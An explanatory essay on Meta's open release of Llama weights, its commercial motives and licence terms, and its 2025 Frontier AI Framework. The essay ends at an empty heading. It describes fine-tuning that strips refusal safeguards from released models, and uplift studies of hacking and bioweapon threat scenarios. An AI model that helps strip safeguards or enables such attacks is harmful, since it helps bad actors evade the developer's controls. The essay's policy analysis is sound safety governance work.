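# Meta's open Llama strategy and Frontier AI Framework: releasing model weights to catch up

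## What is an open-weight model, and where did Meta stand before 2025?

Llama is a family of large language models, the type of AI system used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released the first in February 2023. Over the next two years it let outsiders download its best models and run them on their own computers, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their best models on company servers and sold access. Meta was also behind those three companies for most of that time. A company that is behind has a motive to hurry, and it cannot take back a model after publishing it.

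### Weights, and what their holder can do

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) explains that a language model takes a sequence of words, predicts the next one, and repeats. Its predictions depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts bit by bit during training until the model predicts well. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) estimated that training its 65-billion-parameter model took about 21 days on 2,048 specialised chips. Training produces a set of files containing the weights. Using them takes far less computing power than training, and the 13-billion-parameter version ran on a single chip.

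An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, usually under a licence. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's own products or paid interface.

Someone using a closed model sends text to the company and gets text back. The company can see the request, block it, close the account, or change the model overnight for every user at once. Someone who has the weights can run the model offline, look inside it, copy it, and keep the old version after the developer publishes a better one, all without the company's cooperation. They can also train it further. *Position* (2025), a paper on language models in healthcare, cites the example of Llemma, a capable mathematics model that researchers at Princeton made by training Meta's Llama 2 further on mathematical texts. This cost much less than training a model from scratch.

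Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model, and developers do it themselves before release. A newly trained model only continues text, so they train it again on examples of good answers. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) collected 27,540 such examples for the chat version, then refined the model further using people's judgements of which answers were better. The examples added very little to the two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of original training text, but they had a large effect on the model's behaviour.

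The Centre for Future Generations warns in *Beyond the binary*, a report on open-weight AI, that outsiders can also fine-tune a released model to get round its built-in safeguards.

Those built-in protections are model-level safeguards, such as filtering the training data and teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. System-level safeguards operate outside the model and include input and output filters, monitoring, and account bans. Meta publishes one such filter, Llama Guard, a small model that classifies requests and answers as safe or unsafe. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that adding such protections reduced harmful answers but increased refusals, including refusals of harmless questions. The developer of a closed model runs the filter for all users, whereas anyone who downloads Llama can leave Llama Guard out.

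### Why "open source" is disputed

Meta calls Llama open source, but the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says it is not. Under that definition, a licence may not discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of use. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Initiative objected that the Llama 2 licence does both, because it limits commercial use for some users and forbids certain purposes altogether. Tech Newsday's *Meta's Llama 2 license falls short of open source definition* (2023) reported that any app or service with more than 700 million monthly users needs a special licence from Meta, and that nobody may use Llama 2 to train other language models.

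Very few companies have 700 million users, and most of those that do compete with Meta. The Open Source Initiative only wanted Meta to stop calling Llama "open source"; it did not object to Meta protecting itself from these competitors. It repeated the complaint about the next generation of Llama in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, adding that the newer terms excluded people in the European Union.

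"Open-weight" is the more exact term, since the weights are what Meta releases. Meta's researchers listed the training sources for the first LLaMA and each one's share of the data, but they described the Llama 2 data only as a new mix of publicly available material.

The licence matters less for safety than for competition, because it can deter a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect but can't stop anyone from running the files in private.

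### The Llama models to the end of 2024

Meta announced the first LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It released the model under a noncommercial licence and said it would grant access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. On 3 March, a download link appeared on the forum 4chan and the model spread from there, according to Computing's article *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

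In June two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. Their letter, which the Office of Senator Josh Hawley published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), accused Meta of failing to conduct "any meaningful risk assessment" although wide distribution was predictable. The senators complained that Meta had documented its testing in much less detail than OpenAI had for GPT-4. They also said that ChatGPT refused to write a note posing as someone's son who needed money, while LLaMA wrote it.

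The example is a little unfair, because it compares a finished chat product with a raw model that Meta had not yet trained to refuse anything. The complaint about documentation is stronger. Meta did publish a model card, a short document describing a model's training, performance and tests, and its researchers measured toxic language and social bias. But Touvron and colleagues wrote that these tests were not enough to understand the model's risks. The senators granted that open access can help outsiders find and fix flaws, but they worried that a company can update a closed model when abuse turns up, whereas a leaked one stays available to bad actors permanently.

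Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and this time it let anyone download the model, for commercial use as well as research. It released Llama 3 in April 2024, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 in July 2024, with the largest version at 405 billion. Meta used almost fifty times as much computation to train that version as it had for the largest Llama 2.

The table compares Meta's top model at three of these releases with a strong closed model of the time. The scores are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and all come from papers by Meta's own researchers.

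| Release | Largest Llama model | Score | Closed model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA, 65 billion (fine-tuned) | 68.9 | OpenAI's code-davinci-002 | 77.4 |
| July 2023 | Llama 2, 70 billion | 68.9 | OpenAI's GPT-4 | 86.4 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 87.3 | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.9 |

The first LLaMA was good for its size but not as good as the best models. Llama 2 was further behind, because GPT-4 had come out in the meantime. Touvron and colleagues placed Llama 2 close to GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older model, on general knowledge and school mathematics, but well below it on programming, and reported a "large gap" between Llama 2 and GPT-4. The newsletter Interconnects, in *Llama 2*, judged the chat version about level with ChatGPT at launch, while *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary*, a survey from November 2023, found that it trailed GPT-3.5 on most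 benchmarks.

April's Llama 3 is harder to rank because the Llama Team's paper gives scores only for the July versions. The July 70-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than GPT-4 on MMLU and on programming, but higher on a set of difficult science questions.

The 405-billion-parameter model then nearly closed the gap. In Meta's tests with human raters, it was about even with GPT-4 and had mixed results against the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the remaining gap was wider than the table suggests, because the leading models all score close to 90 there, which leaves little room for them to differ. On difficult science questions, the Llama model scored 51.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 59.4%, and raters also found it weaker than Claude at coding and reasoning.

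By this point Meta was testing for much more serious harms than rude language. The Llama Team looked for uplift, which is how much a model improves someone's ability to carry out a harmful task compared with a baseline, in this case the open internet. In the hacking study, 62 internal volunteers, half of them experts and half novices, attempted a simulated attack using only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama. Neither group did significantly better with the model. Practice on the first attack should have helped with the second, so any bias in the design would have favored finding uplift. Still, with 31 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

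Teams of two spent six hours writing a plan for a chemical or biological attack, some with Llama and some without, and specialists scored the plans. The researchers again found no significant difference and concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of adding to such attacks.

That conclusion concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. The US government agency NTIA used the same measure in its July 2024 report on open models, and counted closed models among the existing tools.

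### Being behind, and saving time on safety

The frontier is the level of the most capable models at a given time. A trailing developer is one whose best model is clearly less capable than the leaders' best. Meta was a trailing developer throughout 2023. Whether it still was in July 2024 is arguable, but the label fit better again after Llama 4 disappointed in 2025. Open-weight models in general have tended to trail the leading closed models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put them less than a year behind in its November update.

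The usual worry about a company in this position is that it will skip or weaken safety testing, safeguards or disclosure to save time or money. Testing takes weeks of skilled work and can end in a delay. If a rival ships in the meantime, the company loses customers and attention, which hurts most when it is already behind. Leading companies feel this pressure too, because they have a lead to protect. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the expert report of that name, describes a trade-off between speed to market and thorough testing for AI companies generally. But a leader can give up some of its lead to make time for testing, which a trailing developer can't do.

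Llama 2 is a small, well-documented example of the pressure a launch schedule can put on safety testing. Meta trained the model in four sizes and released three. Touvron and colleagues explained in a footnote that they were delaying the 34-billion-parameter version because they lacked time to "sufficiently red team" it, that is, to have people attack it in search of dangerous behaviour. Holding that version back was careful, but the footnote also shows that Meta did not have time to finish testing all four sizes before the launch and kept the launch date.

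### The promise in Seoul

One answer to this pressure is for a company to commit itself in advance. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Risk thresholds, the levels of danger that trigger set measures, are the core of a framework. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), argues that decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc without thresholds fixed beforehand. The Forum is an industry body, so this is the companies' own case for frameworks, but it is sensible because it is easier to decide what would be too dangerous before there is a finished model and a launch date.

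Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when Meta promised one on 21 May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul. Meta was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are voluntary. Each company agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

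Two details of the wording matter for Meta. The commitments apply only to frontier models, defined as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On a strict reading, a developer whose best model is clearly behind has promised nothing about that model. The signatories also agreed to protect *unreleased* weights from theft, which can cover a closed model for as long as it exists but covers a Llama model only until Meta releases it.

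The UK government's press release announcing the deal, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), included a statement from Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs. Clegg presented open release as part of the safety effort, citing Llama 3 and the free safety tools Meta had published with it, and said wider access would spread the technology's benefits.

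Two months later, Meta released the weights of the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta had run the uplift studies and published the results, but had not yet said publicly what result would have stopped the release. This did not break its promise, because the deadline was still half a year away. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve companies that had published frameworks by March 2025, including Meta, which published its own on 3 February, a week before the Paris summit.

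## Why would a company that is behind give its models away?

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 together with a letter from Zuckerberg, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. On Meta's earnings call a week later, he told investors that he had explained in the letter why open release was better for developers, for Meta and for the world. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported that sceptics thought Meta had come late to AI and was trying to open up the field by giving everyone a powerful model.

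Both explanations can be true. Zuckerberg made the business case on several earnings calls and in a long interview, and much of it depended on Meta having no AI sales to protect, as is usually true of a company that arrives late.

### An advertising company's incentives

Advertising accounted for $131.9 billion of the $133.0 billion that Meta's apps brought in during 2023, according to Meta's February 2024 earnings call. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud computing, renting out computers and the software that runs on them. If a free model can do the same job, these companies have to cut their prices or lose customers, while Meta's advertisers keep buying ads.

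Zuckerberg made this point as early as April 2023, when LLaMA was two months old and officially for researchers only. In Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), he told an analyst that Meta does not sell a cloud service and so has no reason to keep its basic software to itself. He called this "playing a different game" from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta would publish the tools its products are built on but not the products themselves, just as it had never published the code for its main apps.

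There is some evidence that Meta could give Llama away without hurting its own assistant, Meta AI. The assistant runs on Llama and had more than 500 million monthly users by October 2024, even though any competitor below the licence's size limit could build an assistant on the same model. Competitors did not get Meta AI's built-in place in Meta's apps, such as the search box at the top of Facebook.

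### Making a complement cheap

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, like cars and petrol. When petrol gets cheaper, people buy more cars, so a carmaker benefits even though it sells no petrol. A carmaker can't do much about the price of petrol, but a software company can sometimes make a complement to its product cheap by giving away its own version, because an extra copy of software costs almost nothing.

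Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and AI models can help it sell more. Zuckerberg told investors that he expected AI to write advertisements, answer customers' questions for small businesses on WhatsApp, and help people make things to post. These uses would give people more reason to use Meta's apps or businesses more reason to advertise there. If models are cheap, people and businesses will use AI more in these ways, and Meta will benefit even when somebody else made the model.

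Free models also hurt the companies Meta is chasing. In *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023), Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that a capable free model makes it harder for Google or OpenAI "to compete on price". If those companies earn less from their current models, they have less money to spend on the next ones.

The numbers in this example are invented. One company sells access to its model. Customers buy a billion units of use a year at $10 each, and each unit costs the company $4 in chips and electricity, which leaves $6 billion for research and everything else. Another company sells advertising, not access to models, but it spends $10 billion a year running models inside its own apps.

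The advertising company, which has no model sales to lose, now publishes a model about as good as the seller's. Anyone with enough chips can run it and charge for access, so these hosts undercut each other and the price falls towards cost, say to $5. If the seller matches that price and sells the same amount, it has $1 billion left over instead of $6 billion. Lower prices normally increase use, but even if the seller's sales doubled, it would have only $2 billion left over.

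If outsiders then find a way to run the published model 10% more cheaply, the advertising company saves $1 billion a year. The seller may be able to use the same method on its own model, but the competing hosts will use it too and lower their prices again, so most of the seller's saving goes to its customers. The advertising company keeps its whole saving because it doesn't sell the model.

The example leaves out the cost of training, which the advertising company pays either way because it needs a model for its own apps. It also leaves out the money the company could have made by selling access to the model, which is less if the company is behind. The owner of the best model in the world could charge a lot for access, so it would lose a lot of revenue by giving the model away, while the owner of the fourth-best would struggle to find customers at a good price and gives up much less.

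Zuckerberg made a version of this argument in February 2024, when he told investors that other open models would be available whatever Meta did. He repeated it in podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, published in April 2024 on the day the first Llama 3 models came out. He said that since there were competitive models around, Meta was not "giving away some kind of crazy advantage".

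### What Meta expected to get back

The 10% in the example comes from the same interview, in which Zuckerberg said he expected Meta to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI over time, perhaps a hundred billion or more. If outsiders found a way to do the work 10% more efficiently, Meta would save billions or tens of billions, which he thought was "probably worth a lot by itself". On Meta's October 2024 earnings call, he used 20% instead. Both figures were hypothetical, and he didn't say how much outside work on Llama had saved Meta so far.

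Zuckerberg cited the Open Compute Project as a precedent. Through it, Meta had published the designs of its servers, network switches and data centres. Other companies adopted the designs, suppliers began making the parts in larger volumes, and prices came down. Zuckerberg said this had saved Meta billions of dollars. He also pointed to PyTorch, a free Meta toolkit for building AI systems that became standard across the industry. Outside developers use the same tools as Meta's engineers, so Meta can easily adopt what those developers invent.

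He expected Llama to work in a similar way. Researchers experiment on Llama because they have access to it, and they publish what they find. Meta can then put the improvements into its products quickly because researchers have already shown that they work on Llama. By October 2024, he said, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD were adjusting their chips to run Llama well. This is the closest parallel to Open Compute, since suppliers were adapting to Meta's design at their own expense.

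Another motive was a grudge against Apple. Zuckerberg complained to Patel that Apple and Google control what other companies can build for mobile phones, and that Apple had repeatedly blocked features Meta wanted to launch. He did not want a few owners of closed models to have the same power over AI products. This is a good reason for Meta to build its own model, but it doesn't explain why Meta would publish it, since a closed Llama would have made Meta just as independent of OpenAI.

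In July 2024, Zuckerberg described models to investors as "ecosystems" that Meta could not develop alone, because a model needs tools, compatible chips and connections to other software, and outsiders only make these for models that many people use. If everyone else standardised on a rival's model, Meta could be left with one that was incompatible with everyone else's tools, chips and software. This worry makes more sense for a company that is behind, because developers choosing between closed models would mostly pick a leader's.

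Zuckerberg also told investors in February 2024 that openness helped Meta recruit, because researchers like to work on systems that many people will use. This is plausible, but he gave no figures, and the appeal of openness is hard to separate from that of Meta's salaries and computers. He said Meta would have about 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of that year, which would attract many researchers on its own.

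Open release may also have helped Meta politically, though Zuckerberg left that off his February list. Robison noted that Nick Clegg, writing in the Financial Times, argued against leaving the underlying technology to a handful of corporate giants. That argument suited Meta, which is usually counted among those giants. Zuckerberg argued similarly, telling Patel that he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having a much stronger AI than everyone else than about AI being widespread. It is unclear whether any of this won Meta favour with regulators. In June 2023, two senators sent Meta a critical letter about the LLaMA leak.

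### The terms of the gift

The Llama licences show which benefits Meta wanted to keep for itself. Robison worked out which social media rivals the limit of 700 million monthly users might affect. Snapchat had reached 750 million monthly users, forecasters expected TikTok to pass 834 million that year, and the Chinese app WeChat had passed 700 million in 2016. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told her that the clause looked like a way to stop large competitors from benefiting from Meta's work.

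Zuckerberg told Patel something different, that the limit was meant for cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which could otherwise resell Llama and keep all the money. Meta wanted them to "come talk to us" and share the revenue, and by April 2024 it had agreements with nearly all the big ones. He did not know how much this would bring in and said it was not the main point. Meta therefore had some income from access to its models, but not enough to change its incentives.

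Both explanations fit the clause, which applies to any company above the limit and lets Meta refuse permission for any reason. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) counts users in the month before that version's release. A start-up that later grows past 700 million users can therefore keep using the version it has, but would need permission for the next one. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) still includes the clause.

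Meta was more flexible about the ban on using Llama or its output to train other language models. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison of the two texts, shows that Meta deleted this ban in July 2024. At the time, Zuckerberg was recommending the 405-billion-parameter model for distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one, and the old licence would have prohibited much of that.

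Meta asked for publicity in return. Under the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 licences, anyone who distributes a product containing the model must display "Built with Llama". Anyone who distributes a model trained with Llama or its outputs must put "Llama" at the start of that model's name. Users must also follow Meta's acceptable use policy, and a company loses its licence if it sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes its intellectual property.

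The Llama licences do not require anyone to share improvements. Some traditional open-source licences require programmers who distribute modified software to publish their changes on the same terms. Under the Llama 3.2 licence, people who modify the model own their modifications and can keep them secret. That makes Llama more attractive to businesses, but it weakens Meta's claim that it will get outside improvements back.

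### How many people took it

Llama downloads grew very quickly, by Meta's own count. Meta's *With 10x growth since 2023, Llama is the leading engine* (2024) put the total at nearly 350 million at the end of August 2024, more than ten times the figure a year before. In December Meta reported more than 650 million, this time saying the number included derivatives, the modified versions that other people make and share. The total reached a billion in March 2025, which Meta marked with *Celebrating 1 Billion Downloads of Llama* (2025). By 29 April it was 1.2 billion, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Meta reports that its Llama AI models have been downloaded 1.2 billion* (2025). The article also reported a claim by Chris Cox, Meta's product chief, that developers had made tens of thousands of derivative models.

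These download counts are weak evidence of how many people use Llama. One engineer may download the same model many times, and automated systems often fetch a fresh copy whenever they start up. A small model meant for a phone counts as much as the 405-billion-parameter version. The total also can't go down, so it would keep rising even if most people had tried Llama once and moved on.

Meta's August 2024 post has a better measure, the amount of text that Llama processed for customers of the large cloud companies. That amount more than doubled between May and July 2024. Customers generally pay for this processing, so it is evidence of real use. But Meta gave only the growth, so we can't use this measure to compare Llama with ChatGPT or Claude.

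These figures don't measure capability. People choose a free model to save money, to modify it, or to avoid sending private data to another company, and they may know that a closed model is better. The count rose by about 200 million between March and late April 2025, a period that includes the disappointing launch of Llama 4. The figures do support the claim that Llama became a common starting point for other developers, which is the part of Zuckerberg's case that depends on popularity.

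### Problems with the case

Publishing a model also helps competitors. Zuckerberg told Patel that several companies around the world had built new models using the architecture, or network design, of Llama 2's largest model. He wasn't very worried, because he thought people could only improve an old design so far before Meta's next generation overtook them.

That answer works only if Meta keeps producing better generations. Access is also unequal, since OpenAI's researchers can study Llama's weights and learn whatever is useful, while Meta's researchers can't do the same with GPT-4. The leaders probably have the least to learn from a weaker model. Other trailing developers gain much more because they can skip years of expensive work, so Meta's strategy is better at closing the gap between the leaders and everyone else than at moving Meta ahead of the other followers.

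Whether improvements flow back to Meta is harder to check. A university group that finds a faster way to run Llama will probably publish it, because academics get credit for publishing. A bank that trains Llama to answer questions about mortgages has no reason to publish anything, and Meta would have little use for the result. Social Media Today similarly wrote that the projects Meta was celebrating work independently of the company and may not benefit it directly.

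Meta also made large savings itself. In December 2024 it released Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model that it said performed about as well as its 405-billion-parameter model at a fraction of the running cost. Outside research may have contributed, but Meta has not published an estimate of how much. If a university publishes a faster method for running another company's open model, Meta can often use that method without releasing anything itself.

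The most serious difficulty is that a model has to be good before anyone will standardise on it. Zuckerberg argued that Meta lost little by giving Llama away because other free models existed. But developers can also switch to those models. If Llama falls behind them, researchers will run their experiments on other models, chipmakers will tune their chips for those models, and Meta will lose most of what it was supposed to gain from releasing Llama. Open release can help a trailing developer catch up only if it isn't too far behind, and it has to stay close with every new version. That adds to the pressure on Meta's launch dates.

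This was less of a problem for Open Compute and PyTorch. A server design can be slightly worse than a competitor's and still save everyone money if enough suppliers make it. But businesses choosing a language model often care a lot about whether its answers are right, and switching to a better one can be fairly easy.

### When Meta would stop

Zuckerberg never promised to release everything. Patel asked him whether he would give away a model that had cost $10 billion to develop, assuming it was completely safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," he said. But he thought the decision would be harder if the model itself became most of the product, instead of a component inside Facebook or WhatsApp, because Meta would then be "commoditizing" itself by publishing it. He didn't think that had happened yet.

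The worry was realistic. Three months later he told investors that Llama 4 would probably need almost ten times as much computation to train as Llama 3, and later models even more, so each model Meta gave away would cost more to make. He also wanted Llama 4 to be the most advanced model in the industry. If it had been, Meta could have charged more for access, and so would have given up more revenue by releasing it for free.

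Zuckerberg also said that Meta wouldn't release a model if its abilities had changed qualitatively and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. When Patel asked what sort of change he had in mind, Zuckerberg found it hard to answer in the abstract but said the test would be whether a model showed harmful behaviour that Meta could not mitigate. Patel objected that people can remove a released model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and Zuckerberg agreed that some would try.

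Either condition alone could end open release. Meta might close a model because it had become valuable or because it was dangerous, and the two decisions would look much the same from outside. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to*, reported that he gave the risks of superintelligence as the reason, though by then Meta also had a commercial reason to be careful.

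Written limits would make the two easier to tell apart. In April 2024, Patel told Zuckerberg he wished Meta had a framework like other labs' that listed the specific findings that would rule out a release. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk but said Meta was concentrating on everyday harms such as fraud and violence, which would probably remain the main danger for the next generation or two of models. A month later, in Seoul, Meta promised a framework.

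## What did Meta's February 2025 framework promise?

Ten months after Patel's interview, Meta promised in writing to keep a model private, or stop developing it, if the model would do too much to help cause a catastrophe. Version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, dated 3 February 2025, lists the catastrophes Meta wants to prevent and explains how it tests whether a model would help cause one (Meta, 2025).

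Meta wrote in the framework that it intends to keep releasing models openly. In the announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), it called open release "not optional" if America is to lead in technology.

### From a catastrophe to a test

Meta starts from six catastrophic outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, it describes one or two threat scenarios, which set out who might use a model and how. It then identifies the enabling capabilities, the abilities a model would need for each scenario. Meta tests for these abilities first because it is much easier to test whether a model can solve hacking puzzles than whether criminals could use it to rob a well-defended company.

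| Catastrophic outcome | Threat scenario | Example of an enabling capability |
|---|---|---|
| Automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network | A model runs a whole attack, such as a ransom or theft of secrets, quickly or far below black-market prices | Solving complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional |
| Automated use of serious unknown flaws in popular software before defenders fix them | A model quickly or cheaply finds flaws that would take expert teams a month or more | Finding and exploiting flaws in large, real programs |
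| Widespread economic damage from long-running scams | A model runs the whole scam, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money, far below black-market prices | Planning and completing long tasks with web tools |
| Known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons within reach of less skilled people | Small groups learn to do complex scientific work, or to carry out complex laboratory procedures consistently | Advanced scientific knowledge, explained so that a non-expert can follow |
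| High-impact biological weapons within reach of highly skilled people | A well-resourced group produces a high-impact agent, or makes a medium-impact one equally dangerous | PhD-level proficiency in the relevant speciality |
| New kinds of high-impact biological weapon | A group with extensive resources develops a new agent meaningfully faster | The same proficiency, plus use of biological design tools |

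Meta left out the detailed steps of each scenario and the full lists of capabilities, saying it was still working out how to balance openness with security.

To be on the list, an outcome must be plausible, catastrophic and "net new", and its harm must be immediate or impossible to repair. Meta considers an outcome plausible if someone can trace a path to it and simulate part of that path. An outcome is net new if nobody can already achieve it with existing tools at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill.

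Meta gave several reasons for starting from outcomes. The same ability can be useful or harmful, so limits based on ability alone might hold back harmless models. The disasters people want to avoid also stay much the same even as abilities change quickly. And a short list of outcomes lets Meta concentrate on the most urgent dangers instead of "theoretical risks".

These are good reasons, and many other companies' policies are weaker on this point. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, frameworks often do not explicitly link a model's capabilities to their possible real-world effects. But Meta differs less from other companies than its description suggests. Anthropic's threshold for weapons, as METR quotes it, also describes who could do what harm, because it concerns whether a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to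 make or obtain them.

A model that can't enable one of Meta's threat scenarios may still help cause the catastrophe by another path. Meta argues that it can't, because each scenario is an essential part of the path to a catastrophe. This is true only if every path to the catastrophe includes that scenario.

### The three thresholds

After testing, Meta assigns the model to one of three risk thresholds.

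| Threshold | What the model does | What Meta promises | Who may use it meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | It would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts |
| High | It gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable one | Do not release, and reduce the risk to moderate | A core research team |
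| Moderate | It gives no significant uplift towards a scenario | Release, with safeguards that depend on the test results and the type of release | Depends on the type of release |

There is no "low" level, so Meta never declares a model free of risk.

The critical threshold is Meta's version of the strongest promise companies made in Seoul, which was to halt models that present extreme risks until they can make them safe. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed that commitment in the UK government's press release on the deal. Meta also promised to protect a critical model from theft, but only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". This leaves Meta free to decide that better security costs too much, even for a model it considers too dangerous to develop further.

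Meta's framework judges a model's risk in the setting where Meta plans to deploy it. Its example safeguards include fine-tuning, filters against misuse, blocking users in certain places, and staged release. Most of these only work while Meta controls access, so the same model could be rated moderate risk inside Meta's own chatbot and high risk as a download. Meta can respond to a bad result by keeping the weights private instead of abandoning the model, which makes the "stop development" rule less likely to apply.

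### An invented model goes through the process

Suppose Meta is training a large model that it hopes to release openly and expects to be about as good at programming as the best models available. The hacking results below are invented, but the steps come from the framework.

Before training gets far, Meta chooses a group of comparable models from Meta and other companies, called a reference class, and uses it to decide what to test. Meta would also hold workshops to look for new dangers if it expected the model to go significantly beyond the frontier, but it doesn't expect this model to do so.

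Meta tests an early version for the enabling capabilities. The model solves easy hacking puzzles but fails the professional ones, so it appears unable to run a full attack on a company, and training continues. A later version solves most of the professional puzzles. Meta then has to find out whether the model could carry out the full attack, so it tests it on a simulated corporate network. The model breaks in but never steals the files.

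The model hasn't enabled the scenario, so it isn't critical. Meta still has to decide between high and moderate, so it runs an uplift study. Volunteers with the new model complete the attack within a day 25% of the time, compared with 10% for volunteers who use only existing resources, which by Meta's definition include existing AI models.

Meta has not set a numerical threshold for "significant uplift". It says in a footnote that the science of evaluation is not yet good enough for "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift", and in another it says much the same about the tests for enabling capabilities. Experts discuss the evidence, with outsiders involved "where appropriate", and senior decision-makers at Meta approve the final assessment.

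Numerical thresholds let outsiders check a company's decisions, but Meta's framework has none. Meta is right that any number it chose in 2025 could have turned out badly wrong, and most companies avoid numbers too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' policies and gave eight of them 10% or less for quantitative thresholds. Outsiders could check xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because it put specific thresholds in a draft policy, though it removed them from the final version. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI's Grok 4 model, released between the two versions, had exceeded the draft thresholds for hacking.

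If Meta's leaders judge the uplift in this hypothetical result to be significant, the model counts as high risk and Meta will not release it. Engineers could then train it to refuse hacking requests and test it again, accounting for tools an attacker might add. If the leaders decide that the uplift is not significant, or that the new safeguards have dealt with it, the model counts as moderate risk. A leadership team then reviews the residual risk (what remains after safeguards) and can approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

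Meta does not say who sits on this team, and no outsider can overrule it. Internal approval is normal in the industry. At OpenAI, for example, the chief executive or their designee makes the final decision after hearing from a safety group. But Meta describes its process in less detail than is usual, and Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 15% for governance, against a median of 20%.

Meta also promises to weigh benefits against risks for any model below the critical threshold. It admits that benefits are hard to measure and gives no method for comparing them with a small chance of disaster. The table of thresholds rules out releasing a model rated high risk, so even a large benefit should not justify releasing one. Benefits could still influence the decision, because people who are excited about a model may be slower to call its uplift significant. Google DeepMind's policy, as quoted in the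 December 2025 edition of METR's comparison, also considers benefits. It allows the company to accept lower security for dangerous weights if the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks.

### When a model becomes critical

Suppose a later version of the invented model breaks into the simulated network and steals the files without help. Meta would class it as critical if it would "uniquely enable" the threat scenario. In the appendix, Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as an "essential controlling factor" and says a model is critical if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

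Three days after publication, the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, complained that the word "uniquely" was unclear. It asked whether a model would still count if another model or a small group of human experts could do the same thing. Read literally, the appendix suggests that it would not count in either case, because the scenario could occur without that model. That would make the critical threshold very hard to reach, especially for a company that is behind its competitors. The word could also be read more loosely, so that a model counts if it makes the attack possible for people who couldn't otherwise manage it. Meta should have said which it meant.

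The Center also objected that Meta looks for *all* the enabling capabilities before investigating whether a model could carry out a scenario, so a model that helped with one important step could escape further safeguards. This is partly right. A model missing one ability will not be critical, but it can still be high, since Meta's definition of high includes significant help with key tasks. However, Meta might find one ability missing and never run the uplift study that would have shown the model to be high.

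If the hypothetical model appears to uniquely enable the attack, Meta pauses development and tries to reduce the risk to moderate. It also looks for other barriers that could keep the scenario from leading to catastrophe. For example, the simulated network may have had no security staff, while in a real company someone would notice the intruder and cut the connection. Meta can write a new threat scenario that includes alert defenders and test the model again. If the model cannot carry out the attack against them, Meta can move it from critical to high under a new version of the framework and resume development. If Meta finds no further barrier, development stays paused until it has adequate safeguards.

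This route is sensible because a test covers only part of a real attack, and a company shouldn't have to abandon a model for passing a test that turned out to be too easy. The reassigned model is also still rated high risk, so it stays private unless Meta can reduce the risk further.

But the route lets Meta change the rule after a model has failed to meet it, when Meta has the most to lose by stopping. Writing thresholds in advance was meant to prevent this. Meta does not promise outside review of the change. A barrier that Meta relied on can also disappear later, for example if attackers learn to avoid the defenders.

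### Does the policy cover a model that is behind?

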